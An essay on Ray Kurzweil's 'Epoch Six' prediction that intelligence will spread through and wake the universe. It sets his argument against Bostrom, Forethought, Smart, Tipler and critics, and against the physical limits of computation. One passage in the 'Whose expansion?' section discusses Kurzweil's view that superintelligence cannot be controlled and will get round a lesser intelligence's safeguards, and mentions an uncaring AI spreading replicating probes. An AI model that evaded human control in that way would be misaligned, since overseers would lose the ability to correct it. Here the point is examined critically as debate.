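# Kurzweil's Epoch Six: the claim that intelligence will fill and wake the universe

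## What Kurzweil says will happen

Epoch Six is the last of six stages in the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's history of the universe. In it, he predicts, intelligence that began on Earth will spread outward and turn the matter and energy it meets into computers, until the universe as a whole is intelligent. Kurzweil introduced the stage in chapter 1 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and argued for it at length in the last part of chapter 6. He was the principal developer of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, and he approaches the forecast as an engineer. He extends the past growth of computing power, asks how much computing physics permits, and works out what a civilisation would have to do to keep growing until it reached that limit.

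### The six epochs and the terms

In the book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil describes evolution as working by "indirection", meaning that each stage uses the previous stage's information processing to build the next. Epoch One is physics and chemistry, in which atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. Carbon chemistry gives rise to Epoch Two, biology, where DNA records the results of evolutionary experiments. DNA then guides the growth of animals with nervous systems, which begins Epoch Three, brains. Human brains, helped by an opposable thumb, produce Epoch Four, technology, which holds information in hardware and software designs. In Epoch Five, technology masters the methods of biology, including those of the brain, and merges with human intelligence. In Epoch Six, "The Universe Wakes Up", the merged intelligence spreads through the cosmos.

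Kurzweil attributes this sequence to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and information technology improve exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. For computing he claims double-exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, said that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and in less than one year by 2002. He argues that as computing gets cheaper, people find it worth spending more on improving it, so an industry that consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s had revenue of more than a trillion dollars by 2005. The "law" is therefore a trend with a proposed mechanism, and Kurzweil applies it very widely. In the essay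 *The law of accelerating returns*, he even concluded that share prices would triple if investors took the exponential view.

Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the profound expansion of human capability through merger with machines, which he dates to 2045. He means the word as a metaphor, and growth rates stay finite throughout. The Singularity matters to his cosmic argument because unaided human engineers could not keep up with ever-faster progress. After it, the engineers are mostly nonbiological and improve along with their tools.

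Computronium is matter arranged to perform as much computation as physics allows. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to the 2005 book, defines it as matter "organized at the ultimate density of computation". The word does not appear in chapter 1 of the 2005 book or in the cosmic part of chapter 6, where Kurzweil instead writes of "smart matter", meaning "matter fully saturated with intelligent processes". The two ideas differ slightly, because computronium could run anything, including nonsense, whereas smart matter has to be doing something intelligent. Kurzweil relies on this distinction when he remarks that the particles of a rock are extremely active but compute nothing useful.

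### The passage in chapter 1

Kurzweil gives Epoch Six only a few short paragraphs in his opening list. After the Singularity, he writes in *The Six Epochs*, intelligence will begin to saturate the matter and energy around it, reorganising them to compute at the optimal level defined by the physics of computation, and will then spread out from Earth. The speed of light, as physicists now understand it, limits how fast information can travel. If that limit has even slight exceptions, he expects future engineers to exploit them and intelligence to spread quickly; otherwise it will spread slowly. Either way, he writes, the "dumb" matter of the universe will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he calls "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe."

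As it stands this is a declaration, and a reader has to go to chapter 6 for reasons.

### The argument of chapter 6

Kurzweil's case comes down to six assumptions. He does not number his steps, and he often digresses to discuss black holes, anthropic reasoning and the search for aliens.

1. Computing power keeps growing. Kurzweil measures it in calculations per second (cps), and finds that a thousand dollars' worth rose from 10^-5 cps to 10^8 cps over the twentieth century. If the double-exponential curve continues, the figure reaches about 10^60 by 2100, and a trillion dollars then buys 10^69 cps. (In the book's *Epilogue* (2005) he credits the whole civilisation of 2099 with only 10^60 cps, which looks like the thousand-dollar figure carried over by mistake.)

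2. Engineering approaches the physical limit. For one kilogram of matter Kurzweil sets two ceilings: about 10^42 cps with little heat, which he calls cold computing, and about 10^50 cps for hot computing, with all the kilogram's mass-energy in use. He grants that the technical requirements are daunting. But the engineers to consider, he argues, are those of a civilisation that already has 10^42 cps in every kilogram. Such a civilisation would probably find its way to 10^43, and from there to 10^44, and he applies the same reasoning at each further step. What carries this argument is the presumed cleverness of the builders, since Kurzweil has no blueprint for the climb.

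3. The solar system fills early in the twenty-second century. It contains about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun, so at the hot ceiling its capacity is about 10^80 cps. One twentieth of 1 percent of that mass would give 10^69 cps cold or 10^77 hot. The cold figure matches what the growth curve delivers for a trillion dollars in 2100, which is why the dates fall where they do. Taken literally, the match has an odd consequence: the trillion dollars would buy 10^27 kilograms of cold computer, or roughly half the mass of Jupiter.

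4. Growth must then turn outward. Computing has so far expanded inward, with more elements on each chip, and also outward, with more chips (about 8.3 percent more a year when Kurzweil was writing). Once a kilogram of matter can compute no faster, only more kilograms will help, and once the solar system is in use those kilograms lie around other stars. Computing with subatomic particles might postpone the moment. Kurzweil expects it to be hard enough that the pressure outward remains.

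5. Self-replicating nanobots carry intelligence at nearly the speed of light. A nanobot in his sense is a robot a few microns across with working parts at the molecular scale. Swarms of many trillions set out. A few take root in another planetary system, find carbon and the other elements they need, and copy themselves. The colony can then catch later arrivals that would otherwise fly past, and it can receive its software from home as a transmission. No biological humans make the trip, so critics who worry about crushing the passengers have, in his view, missed the point.

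6. Intelligence ends up steering cosmology. Smart matter still obeys the laws of physics, but Kurzweil thinks it could use them subtly enough to control gravity and the other forces that now shape the universe. He first writes that intelligence appears more powerful than physics, then corrects himself and says more powerful than cosmology. A civilisation at this stage will "engineer the universe it wants", and he calls this the goal of the Singularity.

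The chain also depends on humanity surviving long enough to start it, and Kurzweil has been less sure of that than his talk of destiny suggests. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave a planet at Earth's stage of development "a better than even chance of making it through". In 2005 he added that the Singularity will strengthen people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, so "its full story has not yet been written".

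A civilisation content with 10^77 cps could stay at home. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil said briefly that it would expand because it is the nature of intelligence and evolution to want "ever-greater horizons". He does not explain what all the computing would be for, and seems cheerful about leaving that open. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a character asks what the universe will do in Epoch Six. Charles Darwin is not sure anyone can answer, and Timothy Leary says it will be flying like a bird.

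Kurzweil uses "saturation" more loosely than his definition in chapter 1 implies. He notes in chapter 6 that 0.01 percent of the universe's mass and energy would supply about 10^86 calculations per second, and that future minds could leave the other 99.99 percent unmodified. He would also keep Earth's biosphere, which makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. On these numbers, an awakened universe might look much like the present one from most places in it. That fits poorly with the idea that all dumb matter will be transformed, and he never says which he means.

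### How sure he is

Kurzweil is much more confident in some of these claims than in others, and quotations of him often don't show this. He states flatly that intelligence will saturate the universe, calling this "destiny" in chapter 1 and "our ultimate fate" in chapter 6. He is nearly as firm that a civilisation can fill its own solar system within a few centuries of inventing computers, and that it will then expand at close to the speed of light.

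Kurzweil is careful at first about travel or signalling faster than light. He calls it "highly speculative" in chapter 1 and speculative again in chapter 6, where he adds that his projections for the twenty-first century do not assume it. This is a fair defence, since nothing he forecasts before 2100, including the Singularity of 2045, depends on it. But later in chapter 6 he writes that if he had to bet, he would bet on a way around the limit, perhaps through wormholes or a change in the speed of light itself, and on people managing it "within the next couple of hundred years". He immediately labels the bet as speculation. Elsewhere he is less cautious and has civilisations expanding "at at least the speed of light" as though the matter were settled.

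Kurzweil's unqualified claim in chapter 1 about the destiny of the entire universe depends on his bet that intelligence can get around the light-speed limit. He concedes that if light speed is a fixed barrier and no shortcuts exist, intelligence will stay within "our light cone", the region that something moving at light speed from here can reach. In that case, his argument supports a smaller, though still enormous, claim about the part of the universe within reach.

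### Two timetables

Kurzweil's dates also depend on whether the speed of light limits expansion. He takes the universe's computing capacity from an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, about 10^90 cps. If the speed of light is no obstacle, the double-exponential curve reaches that figure "well before the end of the twenty-second century". Even if the true capacity were thirty powers of ten higher, as one speculative theory of information might allow, the curve would still reach it by 2200. If the speed of light does hold, saturation takes billions of years. On both timetables, the exponential growth of computing ends during the twenty-second century, either because the universe is full or because the solar system is full and nothing else is close enough to keep up the pace.

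The early date comes from the growth curve alone. Kurzweil finds the year in which the curve crosses 10^90 and treats the rest as engineering, without calculating how long it would take to reach a distant galaxy by a shortcut or to rebuild it on arrival. The date is therefore only as reliable as the curve. In 2002 Kurzweil assumed that computing capacity multiplies by a thousand every decade, a rate he called conservative. Thirty decades of that growth give a factor of 10^90, so he told his audience that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years, or by about 2300. Three years later, using the steeper double-exponential curve, he predicted that it would be full before 2200, though he had learned nothing new about how to cross space.

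### From conjecture to destiny, and then to one sentence

Kurzweil held this idea before he named it Epoch Six. At the end of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he conjectured that intelligence would prove stronger than the vast impersonal processes of the universe, and that the fate of the universe was "a decision yet to be made". He contrasted this with the usual view that intelligence matters little and minds are a bit of froth on the surface of those processes. As evidence, he argued that an asteroid apparently struck Earth 65 million years ago with terrible effect, but that humans will be able to detect and destroy the next one. The example does show intelligence overruling a blind force, but an asteroid is a small basis for a conclusion about the expansion of the universe.

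In one respect the 1999 version was quite different from what followed. Kurzweil then thought that a civilisation advanced enough to visit other planets would almost certainly have no unmet material needs, and that only knowledge would still interest it. By 2005 he had added a second reason to travel, the search for matter and energy to hold a growing intelligence. That hunger for matter is what drives the whole outward expansion in chapter 6, and a reader who found the earlier Kurzweil more convincing would have little reason to expect an Epoch Six at all. (He also changed his mind about company, from supposing that intelligent life was probably plentiful to arguing that humanity is probably alone.)

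Kurzweil was already predicting this expansion in his Edge talk of November 2002, where he proposed that intelligence would "trump cosmology". He said it would fill the solar system in the twenty-second century, then spread through the rest of the universe at light speed, or faster if a way could be found. He stressed that the faster version was a conjecture. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), the magazine What Is Enlightenment? asked him whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself. He supposed that one could say so. All the dumb matter nearby would "wake up and become sublimely intelligent", he said, and eventually the whole universe would too. When the interviewer said that some scientists think the universe is already intelligent, Kurzweil disagreed. He thought it would become intelligent through a purely physical process, which he was happy to describe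 as a form of enlightenment. The phrase about waking up became the title of Epoch Six two years later.

Kurzweil says less about the sixth stage in *The Singularity Is Nearer* than in his 2005 book. He goes through all six stages again but gives the sixth a single sentence, in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computronium. None of the book's eight chapter titles concerns space. He still places humanity in the fourth stage, and expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text indistinguishably from a person, which he has long forecast for 2029. The change may be one of emphasis, since he withdraws none of his earlier claims and describes the 2005 book as a glimpse of a distant horizon and the new one as being about the last miles of the path.

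His most recent remarks are again about humans rather than the cosmos, which he was not asked about. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in Fortune in November 2026, includes him among six people commenting on the age of AI. To the question of whether humans can and should merge their brains with AI, Kurzweil answered that the point of humans is to go to greater frontiers, and that putting language and purpose into a machine is one way of doing so: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans."

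## Other cosmic futures, and the critics

Kurzweil writes that intelligence will spread through the universe and that "we" will spread it. Several writers accept much of his view of what advanced technology could achieve, but some of them think humanity could lose that future or a few people could seize it, and others expect a very different future for intelligence. His critics doubt that the universe has a destiny of this kind.

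### A prize that can be lost

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) observed that stars are already burning their fuel with nobody using the energy, and that a civilisation that arrives later finds less of it left. Later writers use the term "cosmic endowment" for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

Bostrom put a number on the loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. He supposed that each star could power 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at once. At roughly a century per life, each century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 every second. For readers who distrust simulated people he also counted biological ones, at 10^10 around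 each star, and still got more than 10^13 lives lost per second. (He set aside a far larger published estimate, 10^46 lives a century, because no known technology could use all the energy it counted.)

These figures are conservative by Kurzweil's standards. Bostrom allows 10^42 operations a second for a star with a planet-sized computer beside it, the same number Kurzweil allows for one kilogram of cold matter. So the argument holds even if Kurzweil's upper limits are far too high.

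Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, even though delay wastes resources. By existential risk he means the danger of an outcome that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could shift the date of settlement by years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of them, which is about the expected loss from a one-percentage-point chance of never getting there. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers have mostly kept the part of the argument about existential risk. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they tend to use the phrase for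 what extinction would forfeit, although Bostrom coined it for the loss caused by delay.

Many people reject the argument's moral premise that a happy life which never begins is a loss. Bostrom considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They have a reason to hurry, because people alive today might die before the technology that could save them arrives, but they must weigh this against the risk of catastrophe. Kurzweil is closer to these utilitarians than to Bostrom's main case. In chapter 7 he warns that even small delays in new technologies can condemn millions to suffering and death, and he says he is "aggressively reprogramming" his own biochemistry to live until better therapies exist.

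### Whose expansion?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges they expect if AI produces a century of technological progress in a few years. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open.

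*How to Make the Future Better* gives two reasons for delay. The first is that the Sun gives out about a billion times the energy that falls on Earth, so a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim that energy and outgrow everyone else without using force. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first allocation of them could last a very long time. But delay works only if everyone able to launch a probe holds back, and the chance to outgrow everyone else gives some of them a reason not to.

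Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes "galactic anarchy", in which settlements are too far apart to punish one another for breaking agreements. In its example, Earl runs hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, for 2 million years as his side of a bargain with Andy. Andy turns out to be a cheat, but by then he has had most of the benefit, and the news may take even longer to reach his other trading partners. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent guardian aboard every probe to enforce property rights wherever it lands. Nobody could recall the guardians, so their rules would have to be right before the first launch.

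People already disagree about how to divide cosmic resources. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for a good outcome, has an epilogue in which people receive claims on these resources and may sell them, so the rich buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a forum post of July 2026, argues against this because a mind that runs on computers could live longer with more usable energy, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The post compares the scheme to post-Soviet voucher privatisation, in which ordinary Russians sold their shares cheaply and a few people ended up with control. It suggests making the shares impossible to sell, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and each further shell later. One commenter objected that people would copy themselves to claim more.

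Kurzweil has little to say about any of this, because he expects humans and machines to merge. AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", he wrote in 2005, and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005) replied, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to merge with machines first. Without regulation, he argued, the gaps in intelligence between humans could grow wider than the present gap between humans and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. He pointed out that "we" also build nuclear weapons, but nobody concludes that a free market should control them.

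Hibbard's larger complaint was that Kurzweil described the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but treated AI briefly. Chapter 8 does have a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, where Kurzweil argued that no purely technical strategy will work because a greater intelligence can always get round the measures of a lesser one. The next year, in *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote more bluntly that "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled." He recommended investing in defensive technologies and giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work, and he expected constructive uses to win out.

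Hibbard thought Kurzweil had overlooked the option of designing the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get around the measures. Machines built this way could then help detect and stop the others. The difficulty then becomes getting a machine's wants right, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Still, Kurzweil's position seems more vulnerable. If superintelligence is beyond control, only the merger keeps human values in the expansion, and the merger might fail or come too late. An AI that cared nothing for people could also send out replicating probes and turn matter into computers. The physical result would match most of Kurzweil's description of Epoch Six, but Bostrom would count it as a catastrophe.

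### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart agrees with Kurzweil that technology accelerates, but expects it to lead civilisations inward rather than out into the universe. In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Smart (2011) proposed that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales of space, time, energy and matter, and end in something like a black hole. To an outside observer, such a civilisation would have left the visible universe. This would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have found no sign of other civilisations even though many Earth-like places closer to the galaxy's centre had a head start of one to three billion years.

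Smart argues by analogy with developmental biology. Identical twins differ in countless unpredictable details but pass through the same stages, because a small set of highly conserved genes (2 to 5 percent in complex organisms) steers development. He suggests that, in the same way, most things in the universe evolve unpredictably but every civilisation goes through a few fixed stages. His evidence that transcension is one of these stages is that the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller regions, from galaxies to the habitable zones of stars, then to life on the surface of single planets, then to cities and perhaps soon to computers inside cities. Complex systems also spread outward, and he expects robots to colonise the solar system, but he thinks each such expansion soon reaches a limit.

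The trend is suggestive, but it depends on what counts as the leading edge at each step. If we track the reach of the most complex things instead of their size, we see humans spread from part of one continent to the whole planet and then send probes past Pluto. The comparison with twins is also hard to check with only one universe to observe, and Smart concedes that proving the hypothesis may be impossible with today's science.

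Smart proposes tests. Radio leakage from each civilisation should reliably stop as it reaches its own singularity, and astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations have already gone. The first test could mislead, since a civilisation that destroyed itself would also fall silent. A shift to cables can also limit leakage, and Kurzweil notes that Earth's radio output had stayed about level for a decade while communications made that shift. The prediction about the inner ring is more distinctive. Smart also needs to explain why nobody sends a message before leaving. *The transcension hypothesis*, the 2012 journal version, gives an ethical reason: a one-way message would make the civilisations that received it develop more alike, so mature civilisations may forbid it.

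In chapter 6 Kurzweil reports Smart's scenario without directly rebutting it. His closest reply is a general argument against all such explanations of the silence. If there are billions of civilisations, he finds it incredible that every one of them has a reason to stay invisible, and he concludes that humanity is probably alone. This is a good point against explanations that depend on choice, because one civilisation that chose to expand would be enough to fill the sky. Smart would say that transcension is a developmental stage, like puberty, rather than a choice. He calls civilisations that remain in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects very few of them. But very few out of billions could still be several, and even one that expanded might be conspicuous.

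Kurzweil and Smart are closer on physics than this suggests. Kurzweil argues that once a computer is as efficient as possible, only more mass will make it more powerful, and that enough mass collapses into a black hole. A well-organised black hole would be the most powerful conceivable computer for its volume, provided that information can get out again, as Stephen Hawking conceded in 2004. Smart also thinks civilisations are heading for black holes, but he and Kurzweil disagree about whether a civilisation that had such a computer would still want the rest of the universe.

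When The Futurist printed responses to Kurzweil's article in 2006, Smart's contribution, *Technology and Human Enhancement*, did not mention space or transcension. He praised Kurzweil's curves but doubted that biotechnology would ever improve much on the human body, which he thought too frail, slow and complex. He called humans "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of what is happening. That bears on Epoch Six, in which Kurzweil's "we" are supposed to decide the fate of the cosmos. Smart's *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) still described advanced intelligence as perhaps "developmentally-fated" to go inward.

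### A mind at the end of time

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a grander ending, most fully in his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his Omega Point scenario, life spreads through the whole universe, the universe collapses, and in the last moments a single mind does an infinite amount of thinking.

The collapse is essential because it supplies the energy. A collapsing universe can shrink faster in some directions than in others, which makes its radiation hotter in some directions, and this temperature difference can drive machinery. In simple models, as the size R of a region falls, the energy of this uneven collapse grows as 1/R^3. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature and grows only as 1/R. The number of bits that can be erased therefore grows as 1/R^2, without limit, so an infinite number of thoughts would fit into the finite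 time left. Collapse also lets signals cross the universe repeatedly, so everything in it can belong to one mind. Tipler identified this final state with God and expected it to resurrect the dead as simulations.

In 1998 two teams of astronomers who were measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If whatever drives the acceleration stays constant, the universe will never recollapse. Its energy thins out and distant regions lose contact for good, so Tipler's mind gets neither its power supply nor its unity. Tipler later argued that advanced life would annihilate ordinary matter in a way that cancels the acceleration and brings the collapse about. This relies on physics that nobody has established, and it makes life responsible for a collapse that his original theory could take from cosmology. (Freeman Dyson had earlier suggested a strategy for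 a universe that expands for ever, in which minds think more and more slowly as it cools.)

Kurzweil's prediction never depended on the universe collapsing. In 1999 he claimed that intelligence would decide the fate of the universe, and added that neither the mass of the universe nor the cosmological constant was the primary issue. No measurement of the expansion can refute that, so the astronomers' discovery doesn't support it either.

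Kurzweil has more sympathy for the complexity theorist James Gardner, who wants a cosmic mind without Tipler's ending. The physicist Lee Smolin had proposed that universes reproduce through black holes, so those that make the most black holes have the most offspring. Gardner proposes instead that intelligent life makes new universes. Kurzweil tries to combine the two ideas by arguing that, since black holes are the ultimate computers, a universe optimised for making them is optimised for intelligence. The inference fails by his own account, because he also says that most black holes, like most rocks, compute nothing useful, so a universe could be full of them and have no intelligence.

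| Future | Mechanism | Speed limit | What its proponent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Six (Kurzweil) | Replicating nanobots turn matter into computers | Close to light speed, perhaps faster | Intelligence, knowledge and consciousness |
| Use of the cosmic endowment (Bostrom) | Settlement of other stars, after securing survival | The case for safety needs no particular speed | Lives worth living |
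| Transcension (Smart) | Compression towards a black-hole-like state | Matters little, since travel is brief and local | Dense, efficient computation and diversity among civilisations |
| Omega Point (Tipler) | Life fills a collapsing universe and uses its energy | Light speed, with the whole universe in contact before the end | Endless thought and the resurrection of the dead |

### Destiny and physics

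The science writer Adam Becker rejects this whole family of ideas. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) attacks what he sees as Silicon Valley's obsession with immortality, AI paradise and limitless growth, and calls its visions implausible and often immoral. According to Grossman's (2025) review, Becker argues that the growth of computing power will end as all exponential trends do, because physics and resources set limits and new technological paradigms get harder to find, and that people understand very little about how the brain or consciousness works. The NZ Herald's reviewer says Becker also dismisses uploading minds because brains and computers are too different. The physicist Paul Davies was gentler in Nature in 2006. He enjoyed the speculation in Kurzweil's book but advised readers to take it with a huge dose of salt.

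Becker also concluded that artificial general intelligence is a long way off at best, but AI's progress since then has made that much harder to maintain. The objection about exponentials does not depend on that conclusion. Kurzweil agrees that the growth will hit a wall, and adds, "But what a wall!" He and Becker disagree about how far away the wall is and whether engineers will get near it. Smooth growth so far cannot settle that, because an exponential curve and one that later flattens look much the same at the start.

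Kurzweil's talk of destiny needs more support than a high limit on what intelligence could achieve. In the 2002 talk he described a cosmos arranged with great precision to let humans evolve, and he emphasizes the physical constants that permit life. The usual explanation, which he accepts in its weak form, is that nobody would be around to notice a universe without life. This explains why observers find themselves in a habitable universe, but it implies nothing about what they will do next. In chapter 7 he simply states that the purpose of the universe, as he sees it, is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge.

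Critics have therefore compared the idea to religion. The writer George Gilder called Kurzweil's views a substitute for traditional faith among people who have lost it, and in one of the book's dialogues Bill Gates tells him that his optimism "is almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers that he began by studying trends to time his inventions, and that his wider views followed from that. This is a fair reply about his motives, but his method, though it works for timing product launches, has only been tested over a few years at a time.

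Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, challenges a different assumption, that intellect must culminate in technology. He argues that a being that already had immortality, perfect memory and unlimited power to process information would not need technology, and that beings close to this might exist somewhere. It is difficult to see how natural evolution would produce one. Still, Vinn shows that a history of six epochs drawn from one planet cannot establish the order in which minds everywhere must develop.

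### What "wakes up" means

By "wake up", Kurzweil means that the universe will have experiences as well as compute more. In chapter 7 he writes that the universe is not conscious yet, or strictly speaking that very little of it is, but that it will be in Epoch Six. He calls an awakened universe "about as close to God as I can imagine". He says that once one accepts that the universe exists, its awakening is less a belief than "an informed understanding", based on the same science.

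Kurzweil's own account of consciousness undercuts the claim that the universe will wake up. In the same chapter he insists that no objective test can conclusively show whether anything is conscious, because scientists can measure behaviour and brain activity from outside but not the experience itself. He expects people to accept that machines have feelings because they will be persuasive and funny, and he calls this a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument. By the same reasoning, nobody could confirm that the universe had woken up, and astronomy cannot forecast that it will.

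He does argue that machines can be conscious. If engineers reproduced in another material everything relevant that goes on in a human brain and body, he asks, why wouldn't the result be conscious? That is persuasive for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the pattern rather than the material, but it only covers close copies of people. It doesn't cover matter that superintelligent engineers have redesigned many times over to get the most calculations from each kilogram, which might have very little in common with a brain.

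It is also unclear who would be having the experience. Kurzweil expects machine minds to merge and stay individual as they please. But a signal at light speed takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind that spanned the galaxy would think very slowly as a whole. Unless there is a way around the speed-of-light limit, "the universe wakes up" would describe a great many separate minds.

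Filling the universe with intelligence would not necessarily be good. Kurzweil says that a world with no subjective experience "may as well not exist", and he defines knowledge as information that has meaning for conscious entities. By that standard, a cosmos packed with unconscious computers would be worth nothing, however fast they ran. Consciousness alone would not make it good either, because conscious beings can suffer. Bostrom assumes that the lives he counts would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions, but such a civilisation might not choose to.

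Kurzweil believes that the choice will turn out well on its own, because evolution moves toward greater beauty, creativity and love along with greater intelligence. But he weakens his own case when, discussing laws on cruelty to animals, he remarks in passing that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, seem to have a blind spot about the massive suffering in factory farms.

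## How much computation matter allows, and how soon

Kurzweil's forecast relies on a physical limit to what matter can compute and a growth curve that reaches it. Physicists know the limit fairly well, and Kurzweil reports it almost correctly for one kilogram of matter. The growth curve has held up less well since 2005.

### One kilogram of matter

Kurzweil's upper ceiling comes from Seth Lloyd. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer of one kilogram and one litre could run if only the laws of physics held it back. To compute, a physical system has to change from one state into another that a measurement can tell apart from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore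 perform at most

operations per second = 2E/(πħ).

A kilogram of matter can supply at most 9.0 × 10^16 joules, the energy equivalent of its mass by E = mc^2. That much energy allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing it among N processors doesn't raise the total, because each then runs at 1/N the speed.

In chapter 3 Kurzweil states the formula as pi times the energy divided by Planck's constant. This is slightly wrong, though the error doesn't affect his later argument. Planck's constant h is 2π times ħ, so the multiplier should be 4. Lloyd and Ng's *Black Hole Computers* (2004) gives the matching minimum time of h/4E per bit flip. With pi instead of 4, the result is 4.3 × 10^50. Kurzweil's endnote gets about 5 × 10^50 because it rounds the energy up to 10^17 joules, which hides most of the error.

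To run at this speed, the computer must use all its mass-energy, so it can't remain ordinary matter. Lloyd models it as a litre of radiation at about 600 million kelvins and compares its memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Lloyd and Ng note that turning a kilogram completely into energy releases as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. The computer must also get rid of errors, and Lloyd calculated that its surface could radiate erroneous bits away fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even then, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts flowing through it, about the power output of the Sun. He concluded that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed. Gravity may also lower that maximum by three powers of ten for highly parallel computing and nine for serial computing, according to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*.

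Kurzweil bases his lower ceiling, 10^42 cps, on an ordinary one-kilogram rock, which has about 10^25 atoms. He assumes that each atom can store about a hundred bits and that each bit can change 10^15 times a second through normal electromagnetic interactions. Lloyd made the same estimate with one bit per atom and got 10^40. Kurzweil bases the extra factor of a hundred partly on a University of Oklahoma experiment, which he describes as storing 1,024 bits in a molecule with nineteen hydrogen atoms. By Lloyd's counting, nineteen protons that can each point two ways hold nineteen bits, so it is doubtful that one molecule stored all 1,024.

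Lloyd's energy rule also supports the lower figure. Performing 10^40 operations per second takes about one electronvolt per atom, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, while 10^42 takes about a hundred, far more than the energy that holds a solid together.

This weakens Kurzweil's argument that a civilisation with 10^42 cps per kilogram would progress to 10^43, then 10^44, and so on. Each step needs ten times as much energy in the logic. Long before reaching the highest levels, engineers would have to do without chemical bonds and then without intact atoms, and what they had learned at one step might be of little use at the next.

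### The cost of forgetting

The energy in Lloyd's formula is energy that the computer must possess, and it need not lose any of it. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that the unavoidable loss comes from erasing information. Suppose a machine resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before. The laws of motion never merge two different pasts into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises their entropy, or disorder, by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T the minimum cost of erasing a bit is therefore

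E = kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat. At that minimum, a kilogram of matter that performed 10^42 operations a second and erased a bit with each operation would give off 3 × 10^21 watts, more than ten thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Reversible computing avoids the energy loss from erasing information by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and returns a 1 only if both are 1. When it returns a 0, you can't tell which of three possible inputs produced it. The Toffoli gate takes in three bits, leaves two of them alone, and flips the third only if those two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, and the inputs are still there. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine keeps its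 intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the program in reverse to clear its memory.

Kurzweil emphasizes this, writing that the foundation of future technology "appears to require no energy". He then admits that sending out answers and correcting errors both generate heat. He says error rates are generally low and gives one error in 10^10 operations as an example. But at that rate, a one-kilogram computer running at 10^42 cps would make 10^32 erasures a second, and at room temperature it would give off at least 3 × 10^11 watts, as much as a few hundred large power stations produce. To keep the heat down to a kilowatt, errors would have to be rarer than one in 3 × 10^18 operations.

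Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked out in 1999 what a planet-sized reversible computer might look like. His design, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like carbon about 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of Earth. Only the outermost 1.35 kilometres computes and stores data. Optical cables fill nearly all the rest, because so many processors need a huge number of connections.

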